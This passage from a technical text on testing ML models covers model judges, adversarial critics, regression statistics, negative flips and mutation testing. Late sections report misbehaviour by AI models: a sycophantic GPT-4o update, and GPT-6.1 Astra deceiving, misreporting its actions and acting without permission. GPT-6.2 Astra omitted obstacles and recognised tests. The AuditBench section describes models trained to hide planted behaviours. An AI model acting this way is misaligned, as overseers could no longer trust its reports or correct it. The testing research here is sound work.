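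Splitting the judgement can make people agree more often. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had 15 experienced annotators choose between responses to 20 queries. Without guidance, their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators who first answered prepared tests reached 0.52, and 89% of the time they chose the response that had passed more tests. But people who follow the same list will tend to agree even if it omits something important, so the higher agreement doesn't show that their choices were better.

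The evidence for model judges is mixed, and some of it is clearly negative. On RewardBench, the LMUnit model agreed with 91.6% of human preferences when it scored only the question "Is the response helpful?". Agreement fell to 81.8% when it scored eight tests that a language model wrote for each prompt. Using only the first of the eight gave 84.8%, so adding the other seven lowered agreement.

Furuhashi and colleagues found that checklists usually helped judges choose between two responses. Six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist. Using checklists only where a judge's repeated verdicts disagreed made a significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type for choosing between responses, but in none for rating single responses. The human ratings of single responses were inconsistent, with correlations between raters of 0.35 and 0.52 on the task's two parts,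 which limits how well any judge could match them. In essay marking, *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) found that asking about each criterion separately tended to raise agreement with people slightly.

The case for splitting is stronger when the aim is to find faults. In a study with 16 researchers and engineers, those using LMUnit found 7.4 types of error on average, compared with 3.2 for those using an ordinary judge. A tester who needs only a ranking should first check whether a single overall question works as well on the same data.

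### Checking only the likeliest failure

Some responses have too many requirements to check one by one. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 facts, and a program may have to handle an unlimited number of inputs. RLAC, short for reinforcement learning with adversarial critic, deals with this by looking for a single failure. Let $R(s,a,c)$ be 1 if response $a$ to prompt $s$ passes check $c$, and 0 if it fails. A response is correct only if it passes every check, which is the same as requiring that

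$$\min_{c} R(s,a,c) = 1.$$

A single failed check makes the minimum 0, so a model called the critic reads the response and proposes the check that the response is most likely to fail. An external validator, such as a comparison with Wikipedia or a run of the code, then determines whether the response passes. The critic earns 1 and the policy earns 0 if the response fails, and the policy earns 1 and the critic earns 0 if it passes. The two models train together, so the critic has to keep finding new weaknesses.

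In the biography experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, 88.9% of the policy's facts were correct after RLAC training, compared with 86.7% for a method that checked every fact. RLAC used about 77,000 validator calls, and the other method used 439,000. On programming benchmarks, RLAC raised an instruction-trained model's average score from 55.1 to 56.6. A method that ran a fixed set of tests for each problem reached 55.9 with about 40 times as many test runs.

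The critic has to keep learning, and the validator has to be reliable. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and a fixed critic, 82.5% of the facts were correct, slightly more than the 81.7% with a learning critic. But this was partly because the policy wrote less, producing 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, accuracy fell to 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%.

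A pass under RLAC shows only that the critic didn't find a failure. Its verdict equals the minimum only if the critic finds a failed check whenever one exists. If the critic finds a given fault 40% of the time, a response with that fault passes 60% of the time, and 13% of the time if the critic makes four independent attempts. RLAC also ignores how serious a failure is, so the dangerous and the incomplete answers about mould would both earn 0.

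### Replacing the reward in control tasks with tests

Designers of robot controllers also have to combine several requirements into one number. In a standard simulated task, a two-legged robot should run at a speed of at least 8 with its torso upright and at least 1.2 above the ground. The usual reward scores standing height $h$, uprightness $u$ and speed $m$ from 0 to 1 and combines them as

$$\frac{3h+u}{4}\cdot\frac{5m+1}{6}.$$

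A robot that scores 0.8 for height and 1 for the rest gets a reward of 0.85. One that scores 0.8 for speed and 1 for the rest gets 0.83, so giving up some height to gain speed can increase the reward. In *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, Yu, Wu and Ke (2026) found that a policy trained on this reward kept the robot's torso upright but too low, even though height has three times the weight of uprightness in the formula.

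The method replaces the reward with two kinds of test on whole runs. Pass-fail tests define success, for example by requiring a torso height of at least 1.2. Indicative tests return a number, such as the height itself, that helps improve the policy. The designer doesn't have to set weights.

Training still needs a way to tell which of two failed runs is better. The method ranks the run that passes more pass-fail tests higher. If both pass the same number, it compares which tests they pass, starting with those that earlier runs passed least often. If the runs are still tied, it compares their results on the indicative tests, starting with the ones that training has improved least. Two runs that pass everything count as equal. A network learns from these comparisons to give each run a score $R$, much as a reward model learns from human preferences.

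Yu and colleagues prove that this kind of training moves a policy in the right direction under one condition. Let $d(\tau)$ be the distance from a run $\tau$ to the nearest run that passes every test. The score must never be lower for a closer run:

$$d(\tau_1) \le d(\tau_2) \;\Rightarrow\; R(\tau_1) \ge R(\tau_2).$$

The proof concerns maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which also rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied. The optimum reweights each run by a factor of $e^{R(\tau)/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ sets how much variety counts. The penalty that keeps a language model close to its original policy leads to the same kind of reweighting. Suppose a policy produces two runs equally often, one at distance 0 with a score of 1 and one at distance 1 with a score of 0. With $\alpha = 1$, the better run's probability rises from 50% to 73%, and the average distance falls from 0.5 to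 0.27. The theorem guarantees that the policy gets no further from one that passes every test, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy will ever pass them all.

The condition is also hard to confirm, because nobody can compute the distances without knowing in advance which runs pass every test. The rule for comparing runs is a substitute for those distances, and it can be wrong. A robot that runs at a speed of 7.9 and narrowly misses all three thresholds passes no tests. One that stands still in a perfect posture passes two, so the rule ranks it higher, though the first robot is closer to success by most ordinary measures. Counting passes would also rank the dangerous answer about mould above the incomplete one. Neither passes every test, but a policy still in training would learn to favour the dangerous one.

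The method matched or outperformed the hand-written rewards on several simulated robots, though it learned more slowly at first. The running robot met all three requirements at about the same speed as the policy trained on the usual reward, but its height, posture and speed varied more during a run. Yu and colleagues suggest adding a test that limits this variation.

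## Using the battery as a regression test after retraining

Building a battery takes a lot of work, so developers want to reuse it on the next version of the component. A regression test is one that programmers rerun after a change to check whether behaviour that was right has become wrong.

The whole battery has to run again after retraining. In ordinary software, a programmer who edits one function can find the parts of the program that use it and concentrate on their tests, but a network has no such separate parts. Retraining adjusts its parameters together, and any of them can influence any behaviour. For example, a cooking policy that learns to get out of its partner's way may stop putting down useless objects.

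Retraining with the same recipe also produces a different policy each time, because training starts from random parameters and passes through random situations. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues used one script to train more than 100 policies on each of four small Atari-style games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the policies' average returns ranged from 350 to 750.

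Adding training data can also cause regressions. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) studies the case where developers collect more labelled examples and retrain the original network on the old and new examples together. The retrained classifier gets many inputs wrong that the previous one got right, even though its training data includes all the old examples.

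Many developers build on a language model that another company hosts and can change without warning. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) describes providers updating such models without changing the version name. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends requesting a fixed version where the provider offers one, and running the tests after every update, however minor. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) adds other reasons to rerun them, such as a new prompt template or a major update to the documents the model searches. Its tests check for broken constraints, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, and don't require the new text to match the old.

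### Choosing tests that outlast one policy

The search methods described earlier look for states where one particular policy fails. The next policy may have no trouble there. Betten and colleagues therefore select tests with a whole set of strong policies. If $m$ policies each try a test $x$, its difficulty is

$$\text{difficulty}(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{number of policies that fail}}{m} & \text{if at least one policy passes,} \\[2mm] 0 & \text{if all of them fail.}\end{cases}$$

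With five policies, a test that four of them fail scores 0.8, and a test that all five fail scores 0. One pass shows that the test has a solution, because the fixed seed makes the successful run repeatable. The rule also discards some tests that are solvable but too hard for every policy in the set.

To avoid near-copies of the same problem, Betten and colleagues use a grid like the one in Mazouni and colleagues' search for varied faults. The grid sorts tests by how much the policies' runs from the test's starting state differ and how sure the policies are of their actions there, and it keeps only the hardest test in each cell. For comparison, Betten and colleagues also took the 2,500 hardest tests without a grid. In the game Asterix, one policy accounted for 91% of the passes on those tests, while the passes on the grid's tests were spread almost evenly over the 20 policies used for evaluation.

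How well one policy's failures carry over to others depends heavily on the game. In Space Invaders, about 88% of the evaluation policies failed in states where a single policy had failed, while in Breakout, about 25% did. If a developer collects one Breakout policy's failures and then retrains with the same recipe, the new policy will probably pass about three quarters of them, which looks like a big improvement even though the new policy is no better overall.

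A high figure can also arise because some of the failed tests are impossible to pass. In a related experiment, only 38% to 49% of the single-policy failures in Space Invaders had a confirmed solution, and Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the others were impossible.

Tests selected with 15 policies were harder in all four games, defeating roughly 5 to 23 percentage points more of the evaluation policies than tests selected from the same candidates with one policy. The benefit of each extra policy shrinks quickly. Adding a policy to $m$ existing ones raises the highest possible score by $1/(m(m+1))$, which is 0.17 for the third policy and 0.004 for the sixteenth, while the computation needed to run them grows in proportion to their number. All the policies came from the same training script, so they may share weaknesses that a policy trained in another way wouldn't have.

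Hard tests expose common faults well but are poor at detecting regressions, because a test can only reveal a regression if the old version passed it. In the game Seaquest, one selected set of tests defeated 92% of the evaluation policies. A typical policy passes only about 8% of those tests, so the rest can't reveal a regression in it. A regression battery therefore needs plenty of tests that the current version passes. *Risk-based test framework* suggests using the main tasks people rely on and failures that developers have already fixed. The Overcooked tests also suit this purpose, since people wrote them from descriptions of situations rather than from one policy's mistakes.

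If the battery is slow, the order of the tests matters. In *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing*, Srinivasan and Kanewala (2021) start with the metamorphic relation that revealed the most faults in the previous version. They then remove those faults from the count and choose again. If relation A revealed faults 1 to 5, B revealed 1 to 4, and C revealed 6 and 7, the order is A, C, B. On three ordinary programs with artificial faults, this reduced the average time to find a fault by up to 68%. A retrained network can fail in new places, so the ordering is more useful for deciding which tests to run first than for deciding which to drop.

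### How large a drop has to be

Consider a release with a battery of 200 tests. The developer runs each test 50 times on the old version and 50 times on the new one. On one test, the old version passed 65% of its runs. The standard error of a pass rate $p$ measured over $n$ independent runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{50}} \approx 0.067,$$

or about 7 percentage points. The new version's rate has an error of about the same size. The difference between the two rates then has a standard error of $\sqrt2 \times 6.7$, or 9.5 points. By the usual 5% standard, a difference has to be 1.96 times its standard error, so the new version must do about 19 points worse before the drop stands out from chance. A fall from 65% to 50% wouldn't count.

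A measured drop below the 19-point threshold may still be real. If the true drop is exactly 19 points, the test will miss it about half the time. The true drop has to be about 27 points for the developer to have an 80% chance of catching it. Smaller drops take many more runs to detect, because halving the error requires four times as many. To have an 80% chance of catching a drop from 65% to 60%, the developer needs nearly 1,500 runs of each version.

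It is better to decide in advance how large a drop is acceptable on each test, and to release the retrained version only if the results rule out a larger one. Suppose both versions pass 33 of their 50 runs. The 95% confidence interval for the difference still extends about 19 points in each direction. A developer who can accept a drop of at most 10 points needs about 175 runs of each version, even if the measured rates are equal. For essential behaviour, the failure rate itself matters, and 50 passes out of 50 are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%.

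### Running both versions on the same seeds

The developer can often learn more from the same 50 runs by giving both versions the same starting states and random seeds. Some seeds are easy for any policy and some are hard, and comparing the two versions on each seed cancels this variation.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 25 seeds | 8 seeds |
| Old version fails | 1 seed | 16 seeds |

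The pass rate fell 14 points, from 33 in 50 to 26 in 50. If the developer had used separate seeds for the two versions, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 15% of the time. Because both versions ran on the same seeds, the developer can use the exact McNemar test, which ignores the 41 seeds on which both did the same. If neither version were better, each of the other nine seeds would be equally likely to favor either version. The probability that at least eight of the nine favor the same version is $2 \times (9+1)/2^9$, or about 4%, so the drop is significant at the 5% level.

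The gain depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two versions' results on the same seed. The standard error of the difference becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)(1-\rho)}{n}}.$$

Pairing lowers the 19-point threshold to about 13 points when $\rho = 0.5$, but doesn't help when $\rho = 0$. Shared seeds help most when the difficulty comes from the starting state, because once the new version chooses a different action, the same random numbers may determine different events. For language models, the developer can pair by prompt, since some prompts are hard for both versions.

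A developer who reuses the same 50 seeds for every release will tend, after many rounds, to keep versions that happen to do well on those seeds. Adding some new seeds each time, and running both versions on them, reduces this bias.

All these calculations compare two particular policies, which is what a release decision requires. Comparing training recipes is harder because policies trained with the same recipe vary. Suppose their true pass rates have a standard deviation of 8 points. If a developer trains one policy with each of two equally good recipes, the difference between the two true pass rates will have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and running the tests more times won't reduce it. Training five policies with each recipe, as Knott and colleagues did, and comparing the averages reduces it to about 5 points.

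### Two hundred tests at once

If nothing has changed, each of the 200 tests still has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference, so the developer should expect about 10 false alarms, roughly half drops and half gains. If the tests are independent, a rule that blocks the release after any significant drop would block more than 99% of sound releases.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each test needs a p-value of at most $0.05/200 = 0.00025$. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, but a drop from 65% now has to be about 35 points to be flagged.

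The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Zang and colleagues adapted for reward models, is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with $k \times 0.05/200$. It finds the largest p-value under its threshold and reports that test and every test before it. Suppose these are the six smallest p-values, and no later one is under its threshold.

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Under it? |
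|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00025 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.00050 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0006 | 0.00075 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00100 | No |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 0.00125 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.0090 | 0.00150 | No |

The procedure reports the first five tests, including the fourth, while Bonferroni would report only the first two. On average, about 5% of the reported changes may be false, which is usually acceptable if a person looks at each one before deciding.

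Another option is to rerun every flagged test with new seeds. Only about one false alarm in 40 will recur in the same direction, so 10 false alarms would drop to 0.25 on average. The second round can also use many more runs per test, because it covers only a few tests.

Neither correction accounts for how serious a fault is. Chishti and Oyinloye propose sorting tests by risk and giving each category its own gate, a standard that a new version must meet before release. Sorting also makes smaller drops detectable. If 10 essential tests form their own group, Bonferroni divides the significance threshold by 10 instead of 200, and a drop from 65% needs to be only about 27 points.

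### Answers that turn from right to wrong

An average can stay the same while many individual answers change. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a negative flip as an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all $N$ test inputs for which this happens:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf 1\big[\text{new answer to } i \text{ is wrong and old answer is right}\big].$$

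A positive flip is an input that the old model got wrong and the new model gets right, and a negative flip is the reverse. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so very different pairs of rates can produce the same change. If accuracy rises from 65% to 67%, the new model may have corrected errors on 2% of the inputs and introduced none, or it may have corrected errors on 35% and introduced errors on 33%.

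Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured such changes in three of OpenAI's commercial models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each. A question counted as improved or regressed only if its pass rate moved by at least 20 points and the change remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. To check for false alarms, they pooled two models' answers to each question, 100 in all, assigned them to the models at random and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. The shuffled answers produced no false changes.

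| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Questions improved | Questions regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
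| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every row contains changes in both directions. A developer who accepted any upgrade with a higher average would have accepted all three changes from 5.4 to 5.5, including the one that made 8.3% of the instruction prompts less reliable. The percentages are probably higher than most developers would see, because questions that every version always gets right can't show a change, and Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which these models did neither almost perfectly nor very badly.

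The 50 repetitions were necessary. When Xu and Wu picked one answer per question from each model, they saw 175 flips from right to wrong across all nine comparisons, each of two models on one benchmark. Only 87 of these flips were regressions by the full analysis, and eight were on questions where the new model had improved. Another 115 of the 202 real regressions did not appear in the single answers. A negative flip rate from one run per question therefore includes chance flips as well as real regressions, unless each model always gives the same answer to a given question.

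Developers can also train a model to produce fewer negative flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises several methods. One is distillation, which trains the new model partly to imitate the old one. Another looks for the best model whose negative flip rate stays below a chosen limit. Others keep the old model running and choose between the two models' answers for each input. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates* proposes averaging the parameters of the old and new networks. Like the robustness measures for reward models, the negative flip rate needs to be reported with a quality measure, because a developer can get a rate of zero by never updating the model.

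### When the intended behaviour changes

Sometimes a test fails because the developer changed what the component should do. For example, a pharmacy might tell its assistant to refuse all questions about doses, and later decide that the assistant should give the dose printed on the label. An assistant that correctly gives that dose will then fail any old test that requires refusal.

The pharmacy should rewrite this test from a written description of the intended behaviour before it sees the new version's results. If it waits, it will be tempted to excuse failures by declaring the tests out of date. It should then run the new test on the old version, which ought to fail because it refuses every such question. If the old version passes, the test isn't checking the change. Tests of related behaviour should stay as they were, such as the one checking that the assistant refuses to recommend more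 than the maximum dose on the label.

Changing a test breaks the comparison with earlier results. The old and retrained models both need a score on the new test, which is easy if the developer has stored the old model's answers. Xu and Wu published all their models' answers partly so that others can score them differently without querying commercial models that may have changed.

The results on following instructions show how much the scoring rule can matter. Under strict scoring, the upgrade from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol lowered the pass rate by 3.9 points. Under a looser rule that ignores small differences in format, it fell by 0.04 points. The strict rule is right when the program that uses the responses stops working if one has an extra line. If the program ignores the extra line, or the developer changes it to do so, the test should use the looser rule.

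If the oracle is a language model, an update by its provider can also shift test results while the policy stays the same. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied this with models that grade search results. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was a better grader overall than version 3.1, but it misgraded 5.7% of the cases that the older model had graded correctly. For minor updates, a prompt that made the grader work through a rubric in several steps led to more of these new errors than a simpler prompt. The paper suggests that a small change in one step can alter the final grade. A developer who replaces the judge should have the new judge grade both versions of the policy, and should check it against labelled examples again.

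After a change to the simulator, the same state and seed in a stored control-task test may lead to different events. Rerunning a policy that used to pass shows whether the test still has a known solution.

### Two release decisions at OpenAI

A battery can protect users only if it covers the behaviour that got worse and a bad result can stop the release. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how OpenAI came to release it. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving and changed its system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

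The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change alone couldn't reveal a fault caused by the combination.

The combined model then did well on OpenAI's general tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

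The user trial was also not fully independent of the training, because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its measures and the new reward used the same kind of data. If people tend to reward flattery, both the training and the trial will favour a flattering model. A narrow test could avoid this by using a metamorphic relation. The tester asks for an assessment of the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and checks that the verdict stays the same. Running this test on the old and new versions would measure sycophancy without relying on people's ratings. Narrow tests would still miss faults that nobody has thought to test for.

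OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and deciding that behaviour problems could block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the user trial looked good. Before that, it had used its deception tests more to track progress than to stop a launch.

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, partly because the model was deceptive (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

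The same model had become better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report. It was also less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task got hard. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within the limits of a task. An overall score could have let the greater persistence offset the overstepping. With separate results, OpenAI could see both, and it treated the overstepping as a reason not to release. Jain's remarks in Mint and in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* include no scores or thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how large the regressions were or how close the decision was.

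OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back and says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI does still release models with some regressions. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to OpenAI's safety report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It was also easier to talk into breaking its rules, and OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the model refuses.

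The safety report also mentions more signs that the model recognised when it was being tested, so its behaviour in ordinary use could get worse from one version to the next while its test scores stay steady.

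## Measuring what the battery misses

OpenAI learned that its battery lacked a test for sycophancy only after it had released a sycophantic model. A tester can look for such gaps earlier by planting known faults and counting how many the battery catches. Software engineers call this mutation testing.

Suppose a tester plants 20 faults, each in a separate copy of a policy, and the battery catches 12 of them, or 60%. The same battery has found nine natural faults in the original policy. If it catches natural faults at the same rate, the policy has about 9/0.6 = 15 of them, so six are undetected. If it catches only 30% of natural faults, the policy has about 30, and 21 are undetected. The estimate therefore depends on how closely the planted faults resemble natural ones. It is also imprecise with so few faults, because catching 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from 36% to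 81%.

### Planting faults in a policy's training

In ordinary software, a tester can plant a fault by editing a line, such as changing > to ≥. A trained network has no such lines, so in *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) planted faults in the training process instead. They derived 15 kinds of fault from 2,787 posts in which developers discussed problems with reinforcement learning, and built eight of them into a tool. One of these faults stops the training too early, and another sets a bad discount factor.

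Retraining alone can change a policy, so the researchers trained ten normal policies and ten faulty ones from the same random seeds and compared them in pairs. A set of tests counted as catching the fault in a pair if the faulty policy failed significantly more often than the normal one.

The table compares an easy set of tests with a hard one by the share of pairs in which each set caught the fault, averaged over the kinds of fault. The easy set contained the 50 situations, out of 200 random ones, in which the normal policy had the most control. The hard set contained 100 situations chosen by a network that predicts failures. DQN, PPO, SAC and TQC are standard training algorithms.

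| Task | Algorithm | Easy tests | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | DQN | 66% | 71% |
| Balancing a pole | PPO | 45% | 55% |
| Landing a spacecraft | DQN | 31% | 77% |
| Landing a spacecraft | PPO | 8% | 73% |
| Parking a car | SAC | 20% | 95% |
| Parking a car | TQC | 3% | 53% |
| Controlling a humanoid robot | SAC | 0% | 17% |
| Controlling a humanoid robot | TQC | 5% | 10% |

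In the spacecraft task with PPO, the easy tests never caught the policies whose training stopped too early, while the hard tests caught 70% of them. For the humanoid robot, even the hard tests missed most faults. All these figures depend on having a normal policy for comparison. A developer whose only policy is faulty will see some failures, but has no normal policy to show that they are too frequent.

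Thomas and colleagues left out faults so severe that any test would catch them. They also left out faults that made no significant difference in the situations used for training, since many changes to the settings do no harm. But this second filter also removes any fault that does harm only in situations the training never included, which is the kind a tester most needs to know about. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023), which introduced an earlier tool called RLMutation, reports planted faults of this kind, which were invisible in the training environment but showed up in modified versions of it.

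### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Faults that are too obvious make every battery look good. When Thomas and colleagues ran both sets of tests on RLMutation's faults, the easy set caught 83% to 100% of them and the hard set 82% to 92%. A tester who relied on those faults would have concluded that the easy tests were good enough.

Planted faults are usually single, simple changes. *AgentAssay* (2026), which concerns tests for AI agents, notes that a high detection rate on planted faults carries over to real regressions only if tests that catch simple faults also tend to catch complex ones. The sycophantic GPT-4o may be a counterexample, since its fault seems to have come from a combination of changes.

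Faults written by a language model can also be unnatural when the model tailors them to a test. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) had an agent plant faults in programs, aiming for faults that only one test in a reference set would catch. Without further instructions, the agent sometimes copied values from that test. One program failed only if its configuration contained two particular port numbers, like the sorter that fails on lists of exactly 19 elements. To try to prevent this, the agent was instructed to change the program's logic. Three AI models then wrote their own tests from the programs' specifications. The best model's tests caught 54% of the 12,130 planted faults, and all three models' tests together caught 59%. These faults were designed to be hard to catch, so the models would probably miss a smaller share of ordinary ones.

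A detection rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) planted 1,084 faults in systems of cooperating AI agents. An outcome-based criterion could detect 1,010 of them, but a safety-based criterion could detect only 177. A battery that caught 150 faults on safety grounds would have a detection rate of 85% if the tester counted only those 177 faults, or 14% if the tester counted all 1,084.

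### Finding planted behaviours in language models

A language model can have a fault that nobody thought to test for, so researchers also measure how often an investigator finds a planted behaviour without knowing what to look for. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained some models on conversations that show the behaviour and others on documents that describe it. They then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour.

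The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat. The most useful extra tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. This tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the tested model continued as plain text.

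Success depended heavily on how the researchers planted and hid the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A tester who tried the tools only on the easiest group would have badly overestimated them.

Some misses happened even though the evidence was available. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of test conversations described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy. People who read a battery's results can make the same mistake, so a trial with planted faults should include whoever interprets the results.

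Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training leaves traces in a network, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than natural ones. But Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available, and a better investigator might find more.

A planted behaviour can also be too weak to count as a fault. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them. Each had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and at a rate more than 20 percentage points above an ordinary model's, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. Only seven met both conditions. If a battery finds nothing in one of the other six, the reason may be that the model shows little of the planted behaviour.

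### Programs that pass their tests and are still wrong

With program code, researchers can measure more directly what tests miss, by adding tests to a benchmark and seeing which previously accepted programs fail. They have done this repeatedly with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An AI agent receives a description of the problem and the project's code, then writes a patch (a code change) to fix it. The benchmark accepts the patch if it passes tests that mostly come from the developers who fixed the original problem.

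*UTBoost* (2025) added tests and corrected the program that reads the test results. It found 169 wrong patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted, and 176 in a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran new, stronger tests on 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or about 20%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

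One task concerns how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The receiving function accepts only text, so a correct patch has to convert other values to text, such as a password stored as a number. The original test tried only a text password, and 25 patches that left out the conversion passed it.

The researchers' first tests rejected at least one accepted patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for relevant lines of code that no test had yet run raised this only to 198. They then wrote tests to reject plausible but wrong patches generated by a language model, which raised it to 251. A test can run a faulty line without checking the result that the fault affects, so the share of code that the tests run is a poor measure of what they would catch.

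Stricter tests can also reject correct programs. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests by hand and found that the tests for 53 tasks required details specific to the original developers' solution. They corrected those tests before producing the figures above. With the 53 tasks excluded, the new tests still rejected 1,683 patches, or about 15%.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, measured the gaps without relying on the agents' patches. They made small changes to the correct patch for each task. For 77% of the tasks, they found at least one altered version that behaved differently but still passed the tests. In one task, the correct patch changed the format of a function's output and updated a second function that reads it. The tests checked only the first function, so a version that broke the second function passed, as did a real agent's patch that did not update the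 second function.

Li and colleagues kept a new test only if the correct patch passed it and at least one altered version failed. They also checked that each test didn't depend on irrelevant details of the code. These tests lowered the scores of the ten best agents by 4.2% to 9.0%, less than Yu and colleagues' tests did. Neither figure is the true share of wrong patches, because some wrong patches will also pass the added tests and some rejected ones may be correct.

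The original tests also rejected some correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the description had serious flaws. For example, one set of tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. OpenAI chose these tasks because they looked difficult, so the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower.

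Even a complete set of tests would check only what a program does. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four project maintainers reviewed patches by AI agents without being told who had written them. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for how strict they were, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had adopted. Some of the rejected patches didn't work or broke other code, but others were just badly written. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest dates from late 2025.

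### What 300 passes in a row can show

When nobody can add enough tests to cover the gaps, a tester can draw inputs at random and put a limit on the failure rate. If the policy fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance that it passes 300 in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

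After $n$ trials without a failure, the upper limit on a policy's failure rate is close to $3/n$ for large $n$. A run of 300 trials without a failure is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. To show that a policy fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure.

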